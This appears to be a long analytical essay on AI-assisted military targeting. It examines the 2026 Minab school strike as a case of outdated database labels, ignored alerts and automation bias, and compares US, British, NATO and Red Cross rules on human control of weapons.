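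American bombers destroyed most of North Korea's cities in the early 1950s without AI, which is some reason to doubt that heavy bombing depends on it. Faster target production may matter most to an army that wants to appear selective. Such an army needs a reason for each strike, and software can produce reasons much faster than analysts can.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early American use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm, although supporters of AI targeting argue that better information should do so. Civilian harm rose after Maven was introduced, but this doesn't show that Maven caused the rise, since the number of strikes and the rules for approving them can change at the same time. People in the United States who might have argued for restraint have also lost influence. According to Newcastle University (2026), the Trump administration almost completely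 dismantled the military's system for preventing civilian casualties and sidelined or fired lawyers who advised on targeting.

### Decisions that went back to people

The pressure to rely on machines can reverse, sometimes within days. B. told Abraham that in the first week of the Gaza war officers attacked almost without considering civilian deaths. The army then cut the number of civilian deaths it would accept for a junior militant from 15 to five. Officers found it much harder to attack, because they could not bomb a house when the whole family was at home. Lavender could still produce as many names as before, but the army's lower limit made many of them unusable. The army later raised the limit again. This was only a partial return to human judgment, since a limit of five is also a general rule. But it shows that commanders can quickly slow a system down without changing its software.

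Patriot's friendly-fire losses in 2003 had a more lasting effect. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's performance and in 2005 called for more operator involvement and control. The board recognised that this would require new software, displays and training. Crews needed a way to see when the system was wrong, and an order to pay more attention would not have given them one.

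Jamming makes automation necessary only as long as radio is the only practical link between pilot and drone. In Ukraine, the Russians since 2024, and later the Ukrainians, have flown drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them. The fibre carries the pilot's commands, so radio jamming can't block them, and the pilot can again watch the target and turn the drone away until the moment of impact. But the spool adds weight, and the fibre can snag or break, so neither side has given up machine guidance.

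In the Iran campaign, a much larger decision went back to people. O'Connor reports that by July, Cooper had told the Pentagon, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the White House that American forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets. Planners could have used Maven to find more by including less important sites, much as the Israeli officers lowered Lavender's cut-off. But the president and his advisers had to judge whether another thousand strikes would bring the war closer to an end, and the speed of the first 13,000 had not settled that question.

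## The Minab school strike: a test of the data problem

On the morning of 28 February 2026, American Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, during classes. The school was one of the first buildings that American forces hit in Iran. It shared a block with a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, which the Americans were attacking. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that military investigators had preliminarily attributed the strike to a targeting mistake. Officers at US Central Command, which was running the war, had worked out the coordinates from old data that still listed the school as a military building.

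Accounts differ on the number of missiles. Bloomberg's September investigation describes two, which hit the school and the ground next to it, according to a summary by Калинин (2026) for the Ukrainian outlet Focus, *Удар США по школе в Иране*. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes three. In its account, the principal moved the surviving pupils to a prayer room after the first missile hit, and the second hit that room.

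Counts of the dead also vary. Iranian officials said in March that at least 175 people had died, according to the Times, while Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, Cohen reported for CNN in July in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the Minab prosecutor's final count of 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Of these counts, only the prosecutor's has a full breakdown, which makes it the easiest to check. It lists 73 boys and 47 girls, although most reports call the place a girls' school.

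### A label older than the school

The building had once belonged to the naval base. Satellite images examined by the Times show that a fence went up between it and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. Three public entrances opened, the nearby watchtowers disappeared, and the site gained a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the US military develop targets, still coded the building as a military target in the data it passed to Central Command. Iran's navy had not been a priority for the agency, whose analysts had concentrated on China, North Korea and Iran's missiles.

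One analyst did notice the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its database entry.

The database at the centre of the system, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The problem extended beyond Iran to Syria, where some of the target data American forces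 had in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

According to The Decoder, the imagery behind the Minab strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the fence had been up for at least three years, and was recent enough to show the mistake. An analyst did spot the changes that year. Newer pictures alone might therefore not have helped an officer who accepted the label and used the image only to find the building.

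### The checks before the strike

The Pentagon's software for developing targets displayed alerts when intelligence needed to be verified again. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes CNN's finding, based on three sources, that officials repeatedly ignored these alerts. Cohen attributes the decision to senior commanders, and two of the sources said the reason was "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war. Analysts could not update all the information in time.

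As the sources describe them, the alerts concerned the age of the intelligence and did not identify the building as a school. A general warning like this is easy to dismiss if it appears on a large share of the list. Suppose 400 of the first 1,000 targets carried one, and 1 in 100 of those was actually a school, a clinic or a block of flats. A commander would see a 99 per cent chance that any single entry was not such a building, but the 400 would include about four of them. In the air-defence example, with a loss of 1,000 for shooting down an airliner and 3 for a review, a case was worth reviewing if the chance of that mistake was above 0.3 per cent. The chance here is 1 per cent, so by that standard all 400 should have gone to a person. At half an hour each, the reviews would have taken 17 people one 12-hour shift.

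Other checks may have taken place without revealing the problem. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that human reviewers would have looked over the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel, but Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone asked. It is also unclear whether Central Command carried out target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

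US doctrine also puts a military lawyer at each level of the targeting process. Just Security argues that a legal review based on the DIA's label would not have found the error. Anyone else who started from that label would have missed it too.

The Pentagon staff working to reduce civilian harm might have started by considering the civilians instead. Under a 2022 plan, the Pentagon had assigned about 200 people to this work. ProPublica reports that about 90 per cent of the work disappeared after Pete Hegseth became defence secretary in 2025, and that Central Command's team fell from ten people to one. The command refilled a few of the posts for the Iran campaign, but according to Bloomberg nobody from the team checked the Minab site before the strike.

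Former members say they would have begun months earlier by mapping where Iranian civilians lived and moved, and by updating the no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected places. It is still unclear whether the school was on that list. Critics of the programme had argued that the laws of war and existing targeting procedures already protected civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders slower to adapt their operations. Much of the case for the team's usefulness comes from people who worked on it. But the search they describe starts with schools and hospitals, so it would not have depended on the DIA having coded this building correctly.

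### People, software or both

In March, officials told the Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they considered a common human error in wartime. The investigators had looked at AI models and other data-processing software. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, gave a similar explanation. The base was a fixed site that had probably been on an American target list for years, whereas the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. By their account, people had missed the changes in the satellite images and either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database.

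A similar mistake happened without AI in 1999, when the CIA used outdated maps to identify a building in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The building was the Chinese embassy, and the American air strike on it killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin".

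Unlike some other early accounts, Klare's mentions AI. He describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, though he calls AI's role unclear and human error the most likely cause. The assessment is hard to reconcile with the long-established list Albergotti describes, unless software compiled the first day's list from older entries.

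Bloomberg's September account, based on Pentagon officials with direct knowledge of the internal investigation, lists flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on Palantir's Maven software. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to detect old or contradictory intelligence by itself. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the source data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. Some headlines went further than the reporting. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) mentions only AI as a cause in its title, but its summary also mentions outdated intelligence and cuts to civilian-harm staff.

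The March and September explanations are mostly compatible. People created the false record and failed to correct it, as the officials said in March. The September account adds a reason others did not catch it. If some officers took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the data were sound, they made an automation-bias error of omission. In that case, officers could have relied on the software too much, as the investigators said, even if it did not malfunction, as Palantir said. Deciding who was at fault would require knowing what the company and the military had told users about the software's limits.

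Commanders chose to go ahead despite software alerts that the intelligence was old, and over-reliance on Maven doesn't fully explain why. They may have assumed that a later check would catch any mistakes, or they may have accepted the risk. The published accounts don't establish which, or whether the staff who trusted Maven had any part in approving this target.

### What the Pentagon has released

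The Pentagon has not published the findings of its investigation. It announced the investigation in March and gave it to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a report to the command in April. In May the head of the command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Crust News, citing a Bloomberg report, says that by October the investigation had been nearly finished for months, but Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. O'Connor reported on 26 November that it was still unreleased.

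Almost everything known about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials, often through one news outlet summarising another. The officials may be describing different drafts, and each may want to protect their own agency. The DIA, Central Command and the makers of the software would all look better if the main failure were someone else's. The changes to the building are better established, because anyone can examine the satellite images.

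Cohen's sources complained that the secrecy also kept the lessons from people who needed them. Central Command "locked down" the interviews with those involved, so only a handful of officers could read them while others were still launching strikes on Iran. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official disputed the criticism, saying that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage and that the delay arose because the failures went back years and involved many layers.

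Others have reached conclusions without waiting for the report. In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and described the failure to update the target database as more than negligence. The State Department said it didn't consider the mission's report credible. Just Security's earlier analysis had concluded that a mistake based on outdated records would probably not be a war crime, which generally requires intent and knowledge, though it might be dereliction of duty under US military law. Under that analysis, a specific warning to commanders about the misclassification could change the assessment, but the warnings that CNN later described apparently weren't specific.

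### What would have stopped it

A more accurate recognition model would probably have made no difference. Military Times mentions Minab while discussing Maven's 60 per cent accuracy at identifying objects, but nobody has reported that Maven misidentified an image of the school as a barracks. The label came from the database. If a perfect model had correctly detected a building at the coordinates, the missiles would still have hit the school.

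A model with a different task might have helped. Software that compared images from 2013 and 2016 could have picked out the new fence and entrances. A language model with access to the web could have found the school, since Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. But a model summarising only the military's own files would have repeated the DIA's label, perhaps with more confidence.

Connecting the analyst's tool to the target database is a more promising fix, because somebody had already done the hard work of identifying the school in 2019. If the connection only added another comment to a long file, a hurried officer could have missed it. If it suspended the target until a named person had resolved the contradiction, the base would probably have stayed on the list and the school would probably have been removed. Military experts told Albergotti that a target identified as a school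 would have been removed. A note that reads "this is now a school" is much harder to dismiss than an alert about old data, though commanders who bypassed one kind of warning could have bypassed the other.

An automatic check against public maps would very likely have flagged the building too. Maps had marked it as a school since at least 2013, according to ProPublica, so the check would have worked even if no analyst had noticed the fence. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that they favour such a check, with people reviewing what it flags. If it flagged 150 of 1,000 targets because a map showed a school, clinic or mosque at or beside the coordinates, seven people spending half an hour on each target could review them all in a 12-hour shift.

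Public maps have their own errors, and an enemy who knew about the check could label a barracks as a school. So the software should send the case to a person instead of deleting the target automatically. The idea is neither new nor technically difficult, but Larry Lewis, who used to advise the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely request features that prevent such harm and so don't get them. That may be changing, since TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes Palantir as focusing on civilian protection.

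More review time would have helped only if reviewers had spent it on fresh evidence. An officer who studied the old entry for two hours instead of 20 seconds would have read the same label, but would probably have found the school by spending ten minutes looking up the address. The military also had seven years between the analyst's note and the strike to check a building that could not move. The United States and Israel chose the day the war began, so commanders could have left unverified buildings off the first day's list and struck them later if they proved to be military, losing little by the delay.

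The ten-person civilian-protection team is the hardest of these to assess. If all ten had spent three months of 40-hour weeks on the first 1,000 targets, they would have had about five hours for each. In practice they would have had other work, and might not have known which targets the planners would choose. But searching for schools near a known naval base is a modest task, and nobody seems to have completed it.

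### Where the case fits

The school fits the category of clear judgment and poor data in Goldfarb and Lindsay's table. Officers didn't need to weigh values to know that a working elementary school was off limits. The goal of destroying the base was clear, but the people pursuing it had false information about one building. Goldfarb and Lindsay call this combination "automation risk" in the 2020 version of the table and "premature automation" in their 2022 article, but here people approved the target. Having a person decide is one of the usual remedies in such cases, and it failed because the people relied on the same record.

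The case also shows that the table can be hard to use, because placing a task correctly requires knowing how good the data are. The data may have looked excellent to officers at Central Command, since more than 150 sources fed Maven and the building had a DIA code. Officers who believed the data were that good would have placed the strike in the safe corner of the table, where routine approval is reasonable. The alerts were the main sign that it didn't belong there.

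Commanders also had to make a difficult judgment about how much checking to give up for a faster start to the war, though it did not concern the school directly. Better data would have made that choice less dangerous, but more checking could have saved the school even with the database as it was. Lindsay's view that data quality depends on institutions fits the case well, because the information existed and the failures were in who had to record it, who had to read it and who could overrule it.

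Minab is strong evidence that an error that a simple web search could have exposed can get past analysts, planners and commanders in the best-equipped armed force in the world. One case can't establish how often such errors happen, or whether Maven makes them more or less frequent. The mistake became public because it killed so many children next to a road full of witnesses with phones. If another missile hit a former barracks that had become an empty warehouse, that mistake may never have been discovered.

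There is also no comparison campaign with the same targets and the same old database but without Maven. Such a campaign might have struck fewer places on the first day and left more time for checks, or it might have hit the school anyway, as American bombers hit the embassy in Belgrade. Lewis advises assessing the effects of operations afterwards, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the tools are making things better or worse. The Pentagon could start with a random sample of 300 of the 13,000 targets it struck. If investigators established the real use of each one and found no mistakes, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 of all the targets were wrong, though that could still mean about 130 wrong targets.

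## Where the human work goes and what the rules require

The person best placed to prevent the Minab strike may have been whoever could have copied an analyst's 2019 note into the target database. When a machine takes over prediction, much of the human work moves away from the moment of attack, to people who prepare data months earlier and commanders who write rules for many cases. Some also goes to junior soldiers, who have to interpret the machine's output on the spot. Official rules on military AI mostly concern the person who approves a strike or supervises a weapon, so they may not cover the people whose choices mattered most.

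### Earlier, higher and lower

People move work to an earlier stage when an hour spent there saves many hours later. A reviewer could need almost 28 hours to dismiss Maven's false detections from one large search in Ukraine. If an engineer spends 100 hours adjusting the model and halves the false detections, each such search takes the reviewer about 14 hours less, and by the eighth search the reviewer has saved more time than the engineer spent. But a change that removes false detections usually removes some true ones too, so the engineer has decided what the reviewer will never see, and few people outside the project will know about that decision.

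People also have to keep the data flowing. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May that his office was rushing four more "tactical data nodes" to Central Command to supply its command software with current information. A strike can depend on the work of the people who install and check such equipment, though they may never see a target.

Other work moves up to commanders, who decide where and when a system can run and leave the individual cases to it. In *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) note that crews may switch on the automatic mode of the US Navy's Phalanx gun only under strict conditions and by a well-known procedure. The researchers want commanders to set similar limits of time, place and context on decision support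 software, and to withdraw permission to use it when conditions change.

The work that moves down to junior personnel often involves judging whether an algorithm is reliable under current conditions. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps who noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. On other occasions, operators switched algorithms off because their accuracy had dropped. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect junior personnel to make this kind of judgment. It requires soldiers to know what a right answer looks like, and they may lose that knowledge if they no longer do the task by hand. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a US Senate committee took this risk seriously enough to propose that the Pentagon assess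 how AI affects essential fighting skills.

### When automation centralises authority

One rule can replace many decisions if the cases are alike and local knowledge adds little. Suppose 50 junior officers meet a total of 150 trucks of a kind their orders don't mention, and each officer judges such a truck correctly 80 per cent of the time. They will make about 30 mistakes, and may spare a truck in one valley while destroying an identical one in the next. If headquarters writes a single rule for these trucks, it will be wrong about all 150 or none. On average, the rule makes fewer mistakes only if headquarters is more than 80 per cent likely to get it right. Headquarters can correct a bad rule everywhere at once, but only after somebody lower down notices and reports the mistakes.

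The trucks may also differ in ways that headquarters can't see. If some carry ammunition and others carry families to market, no single rule will be right for all of them, so authority has to go to people who can tell them apart. Automation therefore tends to centralise authority when cases are alike and distribute it among more people when cases vary.

A network can let people at lower levels make more judgments while also restricting who can make them. Maven gives army artillery staff direct access to satellite data that they could not easily get before, so people at a lower level can now make judgments about it. But Probasco notes that the system can restrict what each user sees according to role and security clearance. Whoever sets those permissions decides who is able to make judgments, even if nobody's formal authority has changed.

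The Pentagon is also centralizing some of its rule-writing. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on plans for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. The Senate committee's draft defence bill had called for a similar command, responsible for joint training and doctrine. A command with those duties would settle many questions that individual units now answer for themselves.

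### Twenty people and everyone behind them

The 18th Airborne Corps is the usual example of an army targeting more with fewer people. It developed its version of Maven in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which soldiers practise the whole targeting process, first in simulations and finally with live fire. The U.S. Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* credits new technology with reducing the life of a target from days to minutes.

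Probasco, whose team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one development exercise, compares the corps's 20 people with the more than 2,000 staff behind the 2003 targeting cell. The comparison is uneven because the smaller figure counts only the people in the cell, while the larger one also includes the people who supported it.

The figure of 20 leaves out many people described in Probasco's own account. At least 21 software and AI companies took part, and interviewees thought the number could be as high as 70. One contractor, ECS Federal, recruited and replaced the others, and another, MORSE, ran continuous tests. Company engineers sat beside soldiers in exercises and went with them on deployments. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took over part of Maven, and the Army Research Laboratory managed the main contracts. Some companies worked at a loss or before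 they had a contract, so even the army's spending would understate the labour.

If each of the 21 companies had ten engineers on the project, the total would be 230 people, and the saving would fall from 99 per cent to a little under 90. With 70 companies, the total would be 720 and the saving 64 per cent. But the same engineers can support many units. If ten cells shared the 210 engineers, each cell's share would be only 21. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US combatant command already uses Maven, so much of the saving is probably real, though smaller than 99 per cent.

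The count also leaves out what the missing staff did besides moving data. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, which builds in checks and balances. Suppose each planner has a one-in-ten chance of spotting a particular mistake, independently of the others. Ten planners would catch it 65 per cent of the time, and two 19 per cent. The gap would be smaller if all ten had read the same faulty file.

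Army leaders want a firing unit to work much faster, making 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. Twenty people sharing this work and doing nothing else would have 72 seconds for each decision, while a single officer who had to approve every decision would have 3.6 seconds. The goal is plausible only if other people have done most of the judging beforehand, or if software rejects most candidate targets without anyone looking at them.

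The corps had unusual freedom to correct its software. Developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to match exercises, and General Michael Kurilla, then the corps commander, assessed them by how efficiently soldiers found and struck targets instead of by development milestones. A Pentagon memo of 9 March 2026 made Maven more permanent. Bloomberg (2026) reports that the US Army will manage all Maven contracts, and that the memo promises rigorous testing and clear lines of accountability. This should help the many units that could never have assembled their own group of companies, but it may also leave a soldier who spots a failing algorithm further from anyone who can fix it. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* suggests putting data and evaluation teams at the regional commands, which would be a partial remedy. This would add people back, but they would work at an earlier stage of the process than the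 people whose jobs disappeared.

### What American policy requires

The main American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve every engagement. Senior officials must review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use, and engineers must test them in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

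Liang points out that the key phrase has lacked a clear definition. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the US government defended this flexibility by arguing that the right level of judgment depends on the weapon, the task and the setting. That is reasonable, since a ship's missile defences and a drone over a town need different supervision. But a commander can't tell from the phrase how little judgment is too little. A letter from religious leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), adds that the directive allows waivers and that a defence secretary can change it without asking Congress.

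The directive covers weapons but not software that only recommends targets, so it did not apply to most of the AI that American officers are known to have used in Iran. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon write guidelines for systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force. Clark called this a "big change".

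Changes since 2025 have mostly favoured speed. That year Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational test office to fewer than 50 staff and ended most of the work on civilian harm. Liang reports that the latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The Senate draft would give that office the job of ensuring that AI systems work in realistic conditions.

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive action against the company. The dispute was partly about who should decide how the models may be used. A supplier's terms of use are a general rule about what a machine may do, written by people outside the chain of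 command. Hegseth's order returned that choice to the government, limited only by law.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, goes further in the same direction. It requires contracts to prevent any company from disabling or materially changing a system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It also calls for reliable, controllable systems and common testing methods, and it gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing fast adoption. The passage that makes commanders accountable for AI lists obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, but the memorandum contains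 no rule on who must approve a strike.

Congress has considered tighter rules. The Senate committee's draft would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a system, and that the military keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a store of reports on failures and near misses, and ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. A separate bipartisan House bill, described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), would require a person to make the final decision to use lethal force. The June drafts were only committee texts. A later version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December and includes a section on standards for networked, autonomous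 weapons against small drones.

### British, NATO and Red Cross positions

British policy, set out in 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the system in real time or setting its limits beforehand, so the British government openly counts earlier work as human control. That suits missile defence well, but it leaves open how long before an attack a person can have set those limits. A 2024 defence ministry directive adds requirements for testing and data and makes named senior officers responsible.

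In 2021, NATO adopted six principles that apply to all military AI, including decision support. Members agreed to use AI lawfully and with clear human responsibility, to test it for well-defined uses throughout its life, to reduce bias in data, and to be able to switch a system off. The principles leave each country to decide who approves an attack.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed much firmer limits in 2021. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people can't adequately predict. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, and mostly where no civilians are present. The rules would also limit the area, duration and scale of their use, and require that a person be able to intervene in time.

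| Policy | Does it depend on data quality? | On how hard the judgment is? | On a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Through testing before use | Only through the word "appropriate" | Yes, but not for each attack |
| White House memorandum | Through testing | No | Through the chain of command |
| Senate draft | Through testing, records and failure reports | Only for nuclear launch | Someone must be able to supervise and stop it |
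| House bill on lethal force | Not its main test | Singles out killing | Yes, for the final decision |
| British policy | Through testing and data rules | Only through "context-appropriate" | Live, or through limits set earlier |
| NATO principles | Through testing and checks for bias | No explicit test | Someone must be responsible |
| ICRC position | Bans unpredictable weapons | Bans attacks on people | Someone must be able to step in |

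The ICRC's position comes closest to using both of Goldfarb and Lindsay's conditions, although its ban on targeting people is also an ethical claim that would stand even if the machine never made a mistake. The government policies deal with data mainly through software testing. At Minab the software may have worked as designed on a record that had been wrong for about ten years, so the mistake could have happened even with a well-tested system and human approval. The ICRC's bans wouldn't have applied, because people chose the target. Of these proposals, the Senate's requirement to record the data behind each target might have helped most, but mainly in tracing the mistake afterwards.

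### Approval and control

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission discussed this gap at its hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) on 16 September 2026. The commission is a bipartisan body of House members with no power to pass legislation. Its witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Oliverio reports that they warned human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. Just Security gives a similar warning and adds that confirmation bias and fading skills, as well as automation bias, can erode an officer's independent judgment.

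The White House memorandum supports the witnesses by defining controllability as being able to monitor how a system operates and what results, and to correct it when necessary. An officer who can approve or refuse a target, but never learns what the strike hit and can't change how the software ranks the next one, has a veto but very little control in this sense. An engineer or the commander who sets the cut-off may have that control instead, but then a policy has to cover them as well.

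David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. The distinction is formally clear, but in practice it depends on what the person adds. The Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each name said he added nothing.

Some critics would suspend the use of AI in targeting rather than try to repair human review. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states agree on rules. This would remove the risk of people approving AI-generated targets without properly reviewing them, but it would apply equally to software that produces a poor target list and software that helps an analyst notice a school.

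### CSET's questions for a commander

Probasco, Toner and colleagues suggest that commanders take a more selective approach by asking about a system's scope, its data and the people using it.

Scope means knowing which uses the developers designed and tested the system for. A model trained to recognise flooded buildings in Houston may fail in Russia or Germany. Whether a tool is suitable also depends on the user. A trained intelligence officer may safely use a language model's summary of reports, while a senior commander who lacks the background may not notice what it left out. The researchers are also wary of chatbots promoted as able to do everything, because soldiers will tend to use them for untested tasks. They advise extra scrutiny of any forecast that doesn't rest on physical laws and directly relevant data. Software can predict where a ballistic missile will land far more reliably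 than what an enemy general will do.

Commanders should ask how a system's data was collected, how often it is updated and whether it supports the system's conclusions. A system that forecasts uprisings may have millions of social media posts but at most a few hundred uprisings to learn from. Data on friendly forces can also mislead if one unit's sensor floods the system with reports while another unit with a bad radio sends none.

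The questions about people concern the organisation as well as the operator. Probasco and colleagues warn that leaders who expect software to save staff may press commanders to "do more with less", which could lead to hasty decisions. This warning applies directly to the figure of 20 people. They recommend training and examining operators, certifying units regularly, making an officer in each unit responsible for AI, and having someone record mistakes and harm, all of which also requires staff.

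The criteria are more practical than the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", because an officer can check when a database was last updated. They are less useful for value judgments, such as how many civilian deaths to accept. They also set no thresholds, so two commanders could ask the same questions about Maven and reach opposite decisions.

### When review costs lives

Restrictions can also do harm. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which calls for urgent attention to autonomous weapons, accepts that there is a serious case for them because AI can handle more information than any human team and can help an army decide faster than its enemy. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told KTVZ that AI is greatly increasing the speed at which commanders must decide. William Bender, a retired Air Force general who favours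 oversight by Congress, warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine that needless controls could lead to missed opportunities, and that restrictions will be hard to loosen promptly as the technology improves.

Suppose drones report 20 rocket launchers near the front. Each strike on a wrongly identified target would kill ten civilians. Each real launcher that fires will kill three people in a town, and half of the real launchers will fire during a ten-minute review. The review catches 80 per cent of wrong identifications. If 10 per cent of the reports are wrong, the review saves 16 civilians on average, but 27 people in the town die because of the delay. If 20 per cent are wrong, it saves 32 and 24 die. The review saves more people than the delay kills only when more than about 16 per cent of the reports are wrong.

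For a fixed target such as a bunker, the same review is worthwhile even if only one report in a hundred is wrong, because waiting does almost no harm. A rule that requires the same check for both targets will be too strict for the launcher or too loose for the bunker. The policies in the table allow for this difference only through general words such as "appropriate", and a requirement that a person be present doesn't address it.

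Strict limits on software also return an army to manual work, which isn't necessarily careful. Probasco describes targeting without Maven as a manual process in which staff collect data, match weapons to targets and seek permission step by step, with many inefficiencies and chances for error. An army that bans the software has to show that its staff would make fewer errors without it.

The launcher example might make the evidence that slow review loses battles look stronger than it is. Its figures are invented, and armies rarely publish how many targets escaped during a review or what those targets did next. An army that kept such records could compare them with the mistakes its reviewers caught, and use the comparison to decide how long to spend checking each type of target.
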